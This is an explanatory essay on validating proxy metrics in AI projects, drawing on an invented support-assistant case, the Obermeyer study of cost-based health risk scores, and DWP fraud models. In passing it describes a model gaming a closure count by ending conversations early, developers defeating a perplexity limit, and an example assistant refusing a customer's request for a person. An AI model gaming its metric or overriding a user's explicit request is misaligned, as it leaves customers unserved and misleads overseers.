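# Validating that proxy metrics measure intended goals in AI development

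## Goals, proxy metrics and what makes a metric valid

A proxy metric is a quantity people measure in place of a goal they cannot measure directly, or cannot measure soon or cheaply enough. AI projects depend on such metrics because developers need numbers to optimize during training and to compare versions of a model, and hardly anything people want from an AI system comes as a number. Validating a proxy metric means gathering evidence that it measures the goal well enough for a particular use. Most of the methods come from psychology, education research and political science, where researchers have spent decades measuring things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology.

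*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which cannot be observed directly. The simplest approach is to use income as a proxy, which assumes that status and income go together. That assumption fails for an artist with a fortune and a tiny income. Similarly, the documentation for COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in US courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, though police arrest some innocent people and many crimes lead to no arrest. US health programmes have also used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need for it. Even for height, the right measure depends on the purpose. Shoes matter if the question is whether someone will hit their head on a doorframe, and standing height matters little for a person who uses a wheelchair.

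### A support assistant

Take an invented case. A company runs an AI support assistant that handles 10,000 customer conversations a week. The company's goal is to get customers' problems solved. Its proxy metric is the number of conversations that the assistant closes without passing them to staff. The system log gives that number for free. To learn how many problems were in fact solved, the company has to pay people to check by hand, and one such check gives these figures:

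| Who handled the conversation | Conversations | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6,000 | 4,800 (80%) | 1,200 |
| Staff | 4,000 | 3,600 (90%) | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,400 (84%) | 1,600 |

The metric is 6,000, which is 1,200 more than the number of problems the assistant solved and 2,400 less than the total number of problems solved.

### Four jobs for one number

A metric can have four uses in an AI project. A training target is the quantity the model is trained to raise, lower or predict. An evaluation score ranks versions of the system. A launch criterion is a level the system has to reach before release, and a monitoring signal is a number somebody watches after release. Branford and Kraft (2026) divide evaluation along similar lines in *The Benchmark Trap* and point out that engineers want to find errors quickly, while operators and regulators want to know whether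 a system is ready and how likely it is to make a serious mistake.

The number of closed conversations suits some of these jobs better than others. It is dangerous as a training target because a model can raise it by ending conversations early. As an evaluation score, it can rank the worse of two versions higher. Staff solve a larger share of their conversations than the assistant does, so a version that takes more conversations away from them may leave more customers without a solution. This assistant would pass a launch rule of "60% closed", but so would one that closed 6,000 conversations and solved half of them. A manager using the count for monitoring would spot an outage within the hour but could miss a slow decline in the quality of the answers. The count is close to ideal for a separate purpose, deciding how many staff to put on shift, since 6,000 closures leave 4,000 conversations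 for people to answer.

A dispute between AI companies in late 2026 turned on the same point. The metric was perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a text has $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of them, then the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

and the perplexity is $e^L$. Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, consists of pushing this loss down, so it already serves as a training target. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a further job for it: developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards, including limits that they agree not to cross until they can understand and monitor their systems better.

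In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The underlying problem is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, where models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly equal pretraining losses, so a limit on loss alone would have treated them the same, even though their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

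Developers might also manipulate a metric that constrained them. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns probability zero to any token containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but the three expect subtler ones. They still favour a limit as one part of a larger scheme. Nobody in this exchange doubts that loss tracks progress in pretraining, but they disagree about how much else it can support.

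### Validity and reliability

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a metric as a measure of the goal for a stated use. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, whether or not that result is correct.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. We can therefore judge a metric's validity only for a stated use. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree.

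Many US school districts have scored teachers with models that infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. One such model gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching hardly ever changes that much in a year, so the measurement was almost certainly unreliable.

A metric can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. Suppose a man who is 178 cm tall writes 183 on every form he fills in. Ask him a hundred times and the answers agree to the centimetre. In symbols, the $n$-th measurement is

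$$\hat{h}_n = h + b + \epsilon_n$$

where $h$ is the true height, $b$ is a constant bias (here 5 cm) and $\epsilon_n$ is random error that averages out to zero. Taking more measurements shrinks the effect of $\epsilon_n$ and does nothing to $b$. The bias need not even be the same for everyone. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding that men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, but that men do it more often and by more. Anyone comparing the sexes with those data would get a wrong answer, and a bigger sample would only make them surer of it.

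Closed conversations are like the man's forms. Two analysts who query the same log will both get 6,000 every time, but that is 1,200 more than the number of problems the assistant solved. Similarly, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, notes that a benchmark, a standard test set that developers use to compare models, can reproduce its score exactly while leaving out much of the ability it should cover. Reliability is still necessary, since a metric that varies randomly cannot track anything. It is also much easier to check than validity, because it only requires repeating the measurement, while checking validity requires some independent way to measure the goal.

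### From idea to number

A metric can go wrong in several places, and it helps to know which. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from political science that describes four levels, from an idea to a number. The *background concept* is all the meanings people attach to a word. For "solved", that might include a product that works again, a customer who feels satisfied and a customer who stops writing in. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, tied to things people can observe. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that produces the numbers, such as a classifier, or guidelines for human raters with a rule for adding up their ratings. The *measurements* are the numbers themselves.

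Getting from the background concept to a definition is the step AI developers most often skip. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both were built by going straight from a broad definition of a stereotype to collecting material from crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as one. Branford and Kraft report a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or none. A definition can also be incomplete. A list of the ways in which text demeans people might omit slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". The support company went from wanting problems solved to using a field in its log, with no definition in between.

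The next step, turning a definition into a measurement procedure, can go wrong even when the definition is sound. The UK's Universal Credit benefit depends on monthly income, which is clear enough, but the system measured it by adding up the wages that arrived in a rolling one-month window. Somebody paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Jacobs and Wallach, who take the case from Human Rights Watch, note that a simple reliability check, moving the start of the window to see whether the measured income changes, would have exposed the fault.

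The data the instrument is applied to may also be unrepresentative. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a finding that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or taking whatever examples were easy to get. If the support company had hand-checked only short conversations in English, its 80% figure might not hold for longer conversations or other languages.

The scheme also includes checking whether the measurements mean what people take them to mean. This is difficult because abstract goals have no set of known correct answers to compare against. Many teams only compare their metric with a labelled dataset. Wallach and colleagues argue that this tests validity in only one narrow sense, and that the labels themselves may never have been validated. The hand check has the same weakness, since a reviewer who sees only the transcript can mistake a polite goodbye for a sign that the problem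 was solved.

Separating the levels takes effort, as Wallach and colleagues admit, and in practice people go back and revise the definition because of cost and feasibility. The main benefit is that people can debate the definition separately from the code. A customer or a member of the support staff can dispute what "solved" should mean without reading any code, and engineers can then check whether the code matches the definition.

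### Kinds of evidence

Evidence of validity comes in several kinds, and disciplines disagree about how to group them. Five recur in work on AI:

- *Content*: does the metric cover the whole goal, or only the part that is easy to count? Closures say nothing about how the 4,000 conversations that go to staff turn out.
- *Criterion*: does it agree with an outside standard for the goal, such as the hand check?
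- *Predictive*: does it forecast what ought to follow if the goal were met, such as fewer repeat contacts? Many writers treat this as a form of criterion evidence.
- *Convergent*: does it agree with other measures of the same thing, such as a customer survey?
- *Discriminant*: does it stay apart from what it should not measure? If closures rise when customers give up, the count is partly a measure of giving up.

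Gaps in content validity can be large. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the capabilities in the EU AI Act's taxonomy. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate (make things up), and none concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. As an example of poor discriminant validity, Wallach and colleagues mention mathematics benchmarks on which scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a system's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

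Agreement between measures can hide a problem they share. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably correlate well with other risk scores that also count arrests. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) therefore accepts agreement as support only where there is a substantive account of why the indicators measure the intended property, and it does not infer validity from predictive performance alone. Perfectly forecasting which issues will be closed, for instance, would not show that closed issues have been solved.

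*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats validation as a chain of inferences, an approach it takes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The chain runs from a performance to a score, from that score to performance on similar tasks, from there to performance in the real domain, and finally to a decision. For the assistant, the inference from log entries to a count is secure, and the inference from one week to other weeks is probably fine outside the holidays. The inference from closed to solved fails for one conversation in five. A decision to cut support staff would depend on that inference, and better logging would not make it more reliable.

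### When people aim at the metric

All of this evidence describes a metric at the time someone checks it. Three ideas from outside AI concern what happens once people start to act on the metric.

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the number of tickets a support assistant closes might track solved problems quite well until the company begins to train the assistant on that number.

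The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. His example was school tests, which can be good indicators under ordinary teaching. When they become the aim of teaching, they lose that value and make the teaching worse.

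In accounting research, surrogation means that managers lose sight of the goal and come to treat the measure as if it were the goal. Tying pay to the measure makes surrogation worse, but it also happens without that incentive. In the support company, it could begin when someone labels the 6,000 closed conversations "resolved" on a dashboard.

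## Stating the goal and choosing the measure that stands for it

The support company went wrong before anybody wrote any code, when it took a field from its log without first stating what it wanted. Avoiding that mistake takes a few conversations and a page of writing. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, describe a way of doing it for hospitals and insurers that works in other fields too. It comes down to five steps:

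1. Name the decision that the system informs.
2. Write down the ideal target, which is whatever the person making that decision would most like to know.
3. Find the actual target, the quantity that the system really measures or predicts.
4. List other measures that the available data would support.
5. Compare what each measure would select, whether that means patients, applicants or versions of a product.

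It can take some investigation to find out what a model actually predicts. The playbook describes a hypothetical health system whose staff use a "risk engine". When asked which variable it predicts, the team lead says it predicts risk. The developer's promotional material shows that it predicts the patient's health care costs over the next year. The team uses the score to find people whose health is likely to get worse and offer them extra help, so the ideal target is the need for care that extra help could address. The word "risk" had been used for both future costs and this need.

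The decision comes first because it determines which errors matter. When a place in an extra-help programme goes to the wrong patient, a sicker one misses out. In an emergency department, a quick first assessment takes little effort, and the serious mistake is leaving someone with a critical condition in the waiting room. Nearly every US emergency department sorts patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgment of urgency with a forecast of the resources the patient will use. To define a better target, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes in the hospital's records. By that measure, the index caught critical conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

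Their other examples show how small the gap between the two targets can look on paper:

| Use | Ideal target | Actual target | How they come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling clinic visits | Patient chooses not to come | Patient missed an earlier visit for any reason | Some patients face more barriers to getting there |
| Predicting disease | New disease | A billing code for the disease | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |
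| Grading knee X-rays | Severity of arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss some causes of pain in underserved groups |
| Discharge from hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility score | The same score has a larger impact on people with low incomes |

The comparison in the last step is easy to skip because measures with similar names seem certain to agree. Suppose the support company is deciding whether to release a new version of its assistant. The new version closes 7,000 conversations a week and solves 75% of them. Staff handle the other 3,000 and still solve 90%.

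| Version | Closed by assistant | Solved by assistant | Solved by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6,000 | 4,800 | 8,400 |
| New | 7,000 | 5,250 | 7,950 |

The new version scores better on two of the three measures, but it leaves 450 more customers a week without a solution. Even an accurate count of the problems the assistant solves is misleading, because the assistant solves 450 more than before while staff solve 900 fewer. A finance director might still prefer the new version because it needs fewer staff. That is a disagreement about the goal, so people can't settle it by choosing a different measure.

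### Cost as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a real counterpart to the risk engine, a commercial product that US health systems used to pick patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are scarce because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States every year.

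The product used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

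Outsiders rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs, predictions and results together. This team had all of them, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. They tested whether the score was *calibrated* across the two groups, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same average outcome. In symbols, with $R$ for the score and $Y$ for the outcome, the test is whether

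$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

The product passed when the outcome was next year's cost but failed when the outcome was health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, more severe kidney failure and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

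Both results hold because, at the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than White patients' care. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. The paper points to transport, job and childcare demands, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. In one randomised trial it cites, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

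Black patients cost less than White patients who were equally ill, but a quick look at the data would have missed this. On average, Black patients in the sample cost more, $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients, because they were sicker.

### Why accuracy could not reveal the error

A little algebra shows why better prediction would not have helped. Suppose, as a simplification, that a patient's yearly cost is

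$$C = kH - dB$$

where $H$ is the number of chronic conditions, $k$ is the spending that each one brings, $B$ is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a White patient, and $d$ is the shortfall in spending on Black patients. Now give the hospital a model that predicts cost perfectly. A Black and a White patient with the same score have the same cost, so $kH_B - d = kH_W$, and therefore

$$H_B - H_W = \frac{d}{k}$$

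The Black patient is sicker by $d/k$ conditions. Nothing about the model's accuracy appears in that expression, so more data or a cleverer algorithm would leave the gap where it is. This is *label choice bias*, the error that arises when a model predicts a recorded quantity that differs systematically from the goal. (A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict.)

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, give a more general explanation by splitting a predictive system into two models. The prediction model maps the inputs to the recorded quantity, and developers can test it on data held back from training. The measurement model maps the recorded data to the goal. Developers cannot learn it from past data or test it in the same way, because the goal is not in the data. It rests instead on assumptions, which often go unstated. For example, a team that trains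 on cost and reports its accuracy has assumed that cost and need are the same thing, even if nobody on the team believes it.

Accuracy checks do catch a different fault, in which an algorithm has the right target but misses it for some groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, are less accurate for Black patients, and comparing their readings with true oxygen levels reveals this. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with dozens of organisations and found wrong targets far more often than this fault. Those organisations are not a random sample, so I would not use the finding to estimate how common each fault is, but it is a good reason to check the target first.

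Trying to make a model fairer by the recorded target can do harm. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) examines a common remedy, which is to fit a separate model to each group so that the system predicts every group's outcomes as well as it can. If the proxy relates to the goal differently in each group, and some further assumptions about the data hold, a model that treats the groups equally by the proxy treats them unequally by the goal. In the hospital's case, perfecting the cost predictions for Black patients would have built the shortfall in their care into the model.

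A thought experiment can reveal such problems before anyone has data. Guerdan and colleagues call it the Oracle Test and credit it to Chouldechova and colleagues. You imagine a model that predicts the recorded quantity perfectly, then ask what would still worry you about using it.

### What other measures would have selected

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how much the disparity affected enrolment. They compared White patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it, and swapped the two whenever the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

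This figure describes the size of the disparity. It is a poor guide to what a better algorithm would achieve, because the swaps rely on the conditions patients turned out to have, and that information isn't available to any algorithm in advance.

For that, the researchers ran a separate experiment. They trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows how much of each outcome the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

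| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label and tolerably on the others. Performance alone might give little reason to choose one over another, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The baseline here differs from the simulation's because the 14.1% comes from a new model trained on this hospital's patients, while the simulation's 17.7% comes from the commercial product.

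A change in the racial mix proves only that the labels give different results. To judge which label is better, we have to compare each with the ideal target, and chronic conditions are plainly closer to a need for care than spending is. They are still a proxy, because doctors can only record conditions in people who turn up, as the playbook notes. The same barriers that lower Black patients' costs may therefore hide some of their illnesses. For this reason the team also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results, although these too exist only for people who were tested.

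The hospital wants to enrol the patients who will benefit most from the programme. According to the paper, health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. Even a perfect measure of illness would identify the right patients only if that assumption held, and someone could be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference. The experiment does not test the assumption, and a label for benefit would require knowing how each patient would fare with and without the programme.

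Doctors corrected for the bad score slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the ones with the worst predicted health.

After the researchers approached the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed only the label, replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The repair needed only a different label, not a new fairness technique, but constructing that label required an understanding of health care.

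### Was cost a reasonable choice?

The manufacturer had a reason to choose cost as its measure. Care management programmes exist partly to save money, and a hospital might save the most on the patients with the highest future costs. The choice was also standard: when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies used similar tools. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice reasonable.

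They reply that total cost is a doubtful target even for someone who cares about money. The programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, and any savings come from preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for patients with high *avoidable* costs. In the experiment, the model trained on avoidable costs found a larger share of those costs than the total-cost model did (21.5% against 18.7%). Black patients made up 21.0% of its top group, compared with 14.1% of the total-cost model's.

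I find this convincing against total cost, but it doesn't settle the choice between avoidable cost and chronic conditions, which select noticeably different patients. "Avoidable" cost also includes every emergency visit and hospital stay, and some of those could not have been avoided. A hospital that runs the programme to save money and one that runs it to treat the sickest could defensibly choose different labels, but neither has much reason to choose total cost, which the industry had settled on.

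### How a recorded target departs from the goal

Cost was a poor measure of need, but a target variable can also mislead because of how an organisation came to record it. Guerdan and colleagues use a causal diagram to trace the reasons. If a model estimates the nutritional content of food from a photograph, the estimate does not change the food, and the main worry is measurement error, a systematic difference between the goal and the recorded quantity. The problem is harder when the decision that the system informs also affects the outcome, as it does in bail, loans, medical treatment and child protection.

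Recorded outcomes partly reflect past decisions. Suppose a county wants to predict which children would be at risk if nobody intervened. Its records include some children who stayed safe because the county helped them. A model trained on those records will underestimate the risk for the children who benefit most from help.

Some outcomes are missing from the data. Courts learn whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a child welfare agency sees certain outcomes only in the cases it investigates. These gaps are rarely random. If judges have mostly refused bail to one group, the data contain few released members of that group, and predictions for the group will be worse.

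Statisticians can sometimes correct for both problems if the records contain whatever influenced the earlier decisions, but often they do not. A social worker may open an investigation because of something a caller said on the phone, and a doctor may act on a test result that is not in the model's data. When an unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome, the usual corrections cannot fully remove the bias.

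The support assistant has these problems too. The company never learns whether the assistant would have resolved the conversations it passed to staff. If customers with difficult problems have learned to ask for a person immediately, the assistant's record will look better than it would on a representative mix of problems, and the company may be unable to identify those customers from the log.

### Predicting what would have happened

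Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that decision-makers usually want to know something that no record could contain. In his main example, from 1995, Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. The network did well, with an AUC of 0.86. This means that, given a randomly chosen patient who died and another who survived, it assigned a higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time.

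Another algorithm, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true in the data because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and often sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent home the patients who most needed to be admitted.

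The labels in this case were accurate, and death was the outcome of interest, not a proxy for another outcome as cost was for need. But the doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care, and the records showed what happened under the care patients actually got. Tal calls this difference *target specification bias*. Unlike label choice bias, it can't be fixed by finding a better label, because data about a world with equal care do not exist.

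Tal argues that labels, even accurate and representative ones, should not be confused with the thing they stand for. This answers the objection that machine learning finds patterns in the actual world, so a model that reproduces such labels has done its job. Tal points to how physicists treat clocks. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom undisturbed by any outside force, which no laboratory has. The people who run atomic clocks therefore estimate how far each clock departs from this ideal and include that in its stated uncertainty. Developers could similarly report accuracy relative to the decision-maker's intended target, with an allowance for the gap between the labels and that target.

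This is good advice but hard to follow in medicine, where there is much less theory about the gap than physics provides for caesium. It is most useful for correcting how people write the ideal target. "Risk of death" is incomplete because the admitting doctor needs to know the "risk of death if we send this patient home". Writing the target in full makes it clear that records of patients in intensive care will not supply it directly. For the support company, the equivalent is the number of problems solved that staff would not have solved anyway.

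### When extra inputs make a model worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model every available input can make it worse when the label is a biased proxy. Developers commonly do this on the theory that useful inputs help and useless ones do no harm.

Suppose two people have identical arrest records but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and where people live has little effect on whether they commit crimes. The person in the heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences for the same number of arrests, and so is less likely to offend in future. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, because the area is still heavily policed. Adding neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests therefore improves its predictions of arrest but pushes its estimate of crime in the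 wrong direction.

The general condition concerns the signs of two relationships. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy, $X$ the inputs already in the model and $Z$ the candidate input. Provided the larger model is linear in $Z$, leaving $Z$ out gives better predictions of $Y$ when

$$\operatorname{sign} E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] = -\operatorname{sign} E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)]$$

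Among people who are alike on the other inputs, $Z$ rises with the proxy and falls with the truth, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice that more information helps generally holds.

The three researchers tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

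This qualifies the playbook's warning that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. The bias remains, but its size depends on the inputs. A team that cannot get a better label can partly remedy the bias by dropping inputs with no direct bearing on need. Checking the condition requires data on the true outcome, which the team usually lacks. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample, or testing whether the choice of inputs changes under a range of plausible assumptions.

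### Refused payments as a measure of fraud

The same questions apply to a British system for which nobody has published a full analysis. People who claim Universal Credit can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, and a member of staff then approves or declines each flagged request. The public record of the system, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent and the target variable as based on the outcomes of past requests.

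Fraud involves intent, but staff can refuse a payment for other reasons. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flagged request as a correct referral if staff later refused payment, so a refusal over an honest mistake on the form would count as a fraud caught. The assessment does not show how often this happens, and anyone judging the metric should ask for that number early. The department's estimate of losses on advances, between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, also combines fraud and error.

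DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. The comparison has two strengths. Staff also review a random sample of requests, so the department learns about some cases that the model would not have flagged, and reviewers do not know whether the model flagged a request. But the comparison again uses staff decisions as the measure of fraud, so the result is strong evidence that the model finds requests that staff will refuse and weaker evidence that it finds fraud.

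Outsiders have trouble learning more than this, because DWP withholds the details of its training data, saying that fraudsters could exploit them. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 freedom-of-information requests about the department's fraud detection and found that DWP had fully answered seven. This lack of access matters more as the number of models grows, and the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted four more machine learning models in development and testing.

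The fairness assessment found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff were no more likely to refuse them once flagged. For some age groups, it flagged more people and was right less often. DWP plans to retrain the model in response. If the new version is trained on the same outcomes, it may predict refusals more evenly across these groups, but the department will still need to find out how many of the refusals were fraud.

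## Finding and settling conflicts over what to measure

A benefits office and an honest claimant can agree on every fact about a fraud model and still want to judge it by different numbers. The office wants to know how often the model's flags are correct, because every investigation takes staff time. The claimant wants to know how often the model flags people who have done nothing wrong. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so reporting only the office's number favors the office, even if unintentionally.

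The support company made a similar choice when it counted closed conversations. The count suits the finance department, which pays for staff time. Nobody had to argue for putting finance first, because the number was already in the log. A team can make such a choice explicit by identifying everyone the system affects, asking each group what it would count as success and as harm, putting the answers in a table, and then showing people the cases that competing metrics score differently.

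### Bringing the conflict into the open

The list of affected people should go beyond those who use or pay for the system. Some of the support company's customers have stopped contacting it and don't appear in the log. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, also asks the project team to consider how its own position relates to that of the people affected. The team then decides what it wants from involving them before choosing a method, and revisits both decisions as the project goes on.

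When asked to name their values, people tend to give words like "trust", which everyone supports. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) had this problem when writing a set of cards for designers of AI products, described in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition*. Early cards that took their wording straight from ethical frameworks were too abstract, so the team added prompts about particular situations. A support company could likewise ask staff to describe a conversation that went badly and say what made it bad.

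An *ethical matrix* is a convenient place to put the answers. Ben Mepham devised it for questions in bioethics, such as the impact of new technologies in farming. As Muhlenbach (2020), in *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems*, describes it, each row is a stakeholder, each column is a value, and each cell holds the main thing that stakeholder needs under that value. Here is one for the support assistant, with the three values from Mepham's original examples:

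| | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The problem gets solved | They can reach a person when they ask | The chance of a solution does not depend on their language |
| Support staff | The workload is bearable | They can take over a conversation | Their targets allow for harder cases |
| Finance department | Each solved problem costs less | It can plan the staffing budget | Savings do not reappear as costs in another department |

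Comparing a metric with the cells shows whose interests it covers. The number of closed conversations helps with the staffing budget but provides little information about anything else. The total number of problems solved covers the top left cell, but a company could raise it while making staff miserable.

Empty cells are also useful because they show where a group has no stake in a value. In Muhlenbach's matrix for a service that recommends music from independent labels, listeners and artists both wanted diverse recommendations, but the labels had no stake in diversity because they often specialise in one genre. Muhlenbach considers choosing the columns one of the hardest parts of the method and suggests adapting a published list of values to the project. Another weakness is that the matrix gives every cell the same space, regardless of how much is at stake. And if the team fills it in alone,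 the customers' row contains only the team's guesses about what customers value.

People often find out what they want from a metric when they see what it does to particular cases. The support company's hand check makes these easy to find. "Closed by the assistant" and "solved" disagree on 4,800 of the 10,000 weekly conversations: 1,200 that the assistant closed without solving the problem, and 3,600 that staff solved. The company could draw a few from each set and add some awkward ones:

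| Conversation | Closed by assistant | Solved | Customer satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer receives the wrong form and stops replying | Yes | No | No |
| Assistant passes a billing error to staff, who fix it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant correctly explains that no refund is due | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Customer asks for a person, but the assistant refuses and fixes the fault itself | Yes | Yes | No |

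Each group then says which of these it would call a success. Few people in finance would call the first a success after reading it. The last is likely to cause more argument, because the customer got a solution but could no longer reach a person.

### Facts, meanings and priorities

Some disagreements over a metric are about facts. Suppose the finance director thinks that customers who stop writing have what they need, while the support staff think those customers have given up. The company can settle this by phoning 200 of them and asking.

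The two sides disagree about whether a correct refusal of a refund counts as "solved." They agree on what happened but not on what the goal means, so a phone survey would not help. Data can still show how much the choice matters. If these refusals make up 1% of closures, the company can adopt either definition, but if they make up 20%, it needs to decide carefully.

People can agree on the facts and definitions but still disagree about priorities. For example, the new version of the assistant hands 1,000 fewer conversations a week to staff but leaves 450 more customers without a solution. If a conversation with staff costs £6, the company saves £6,000 a week, or about £13 for each additional customer left without a solution. Data can show the size of this trade-off but not whether it is worthwhile, particularly as the company keeps the savings and the customers bear the loss.

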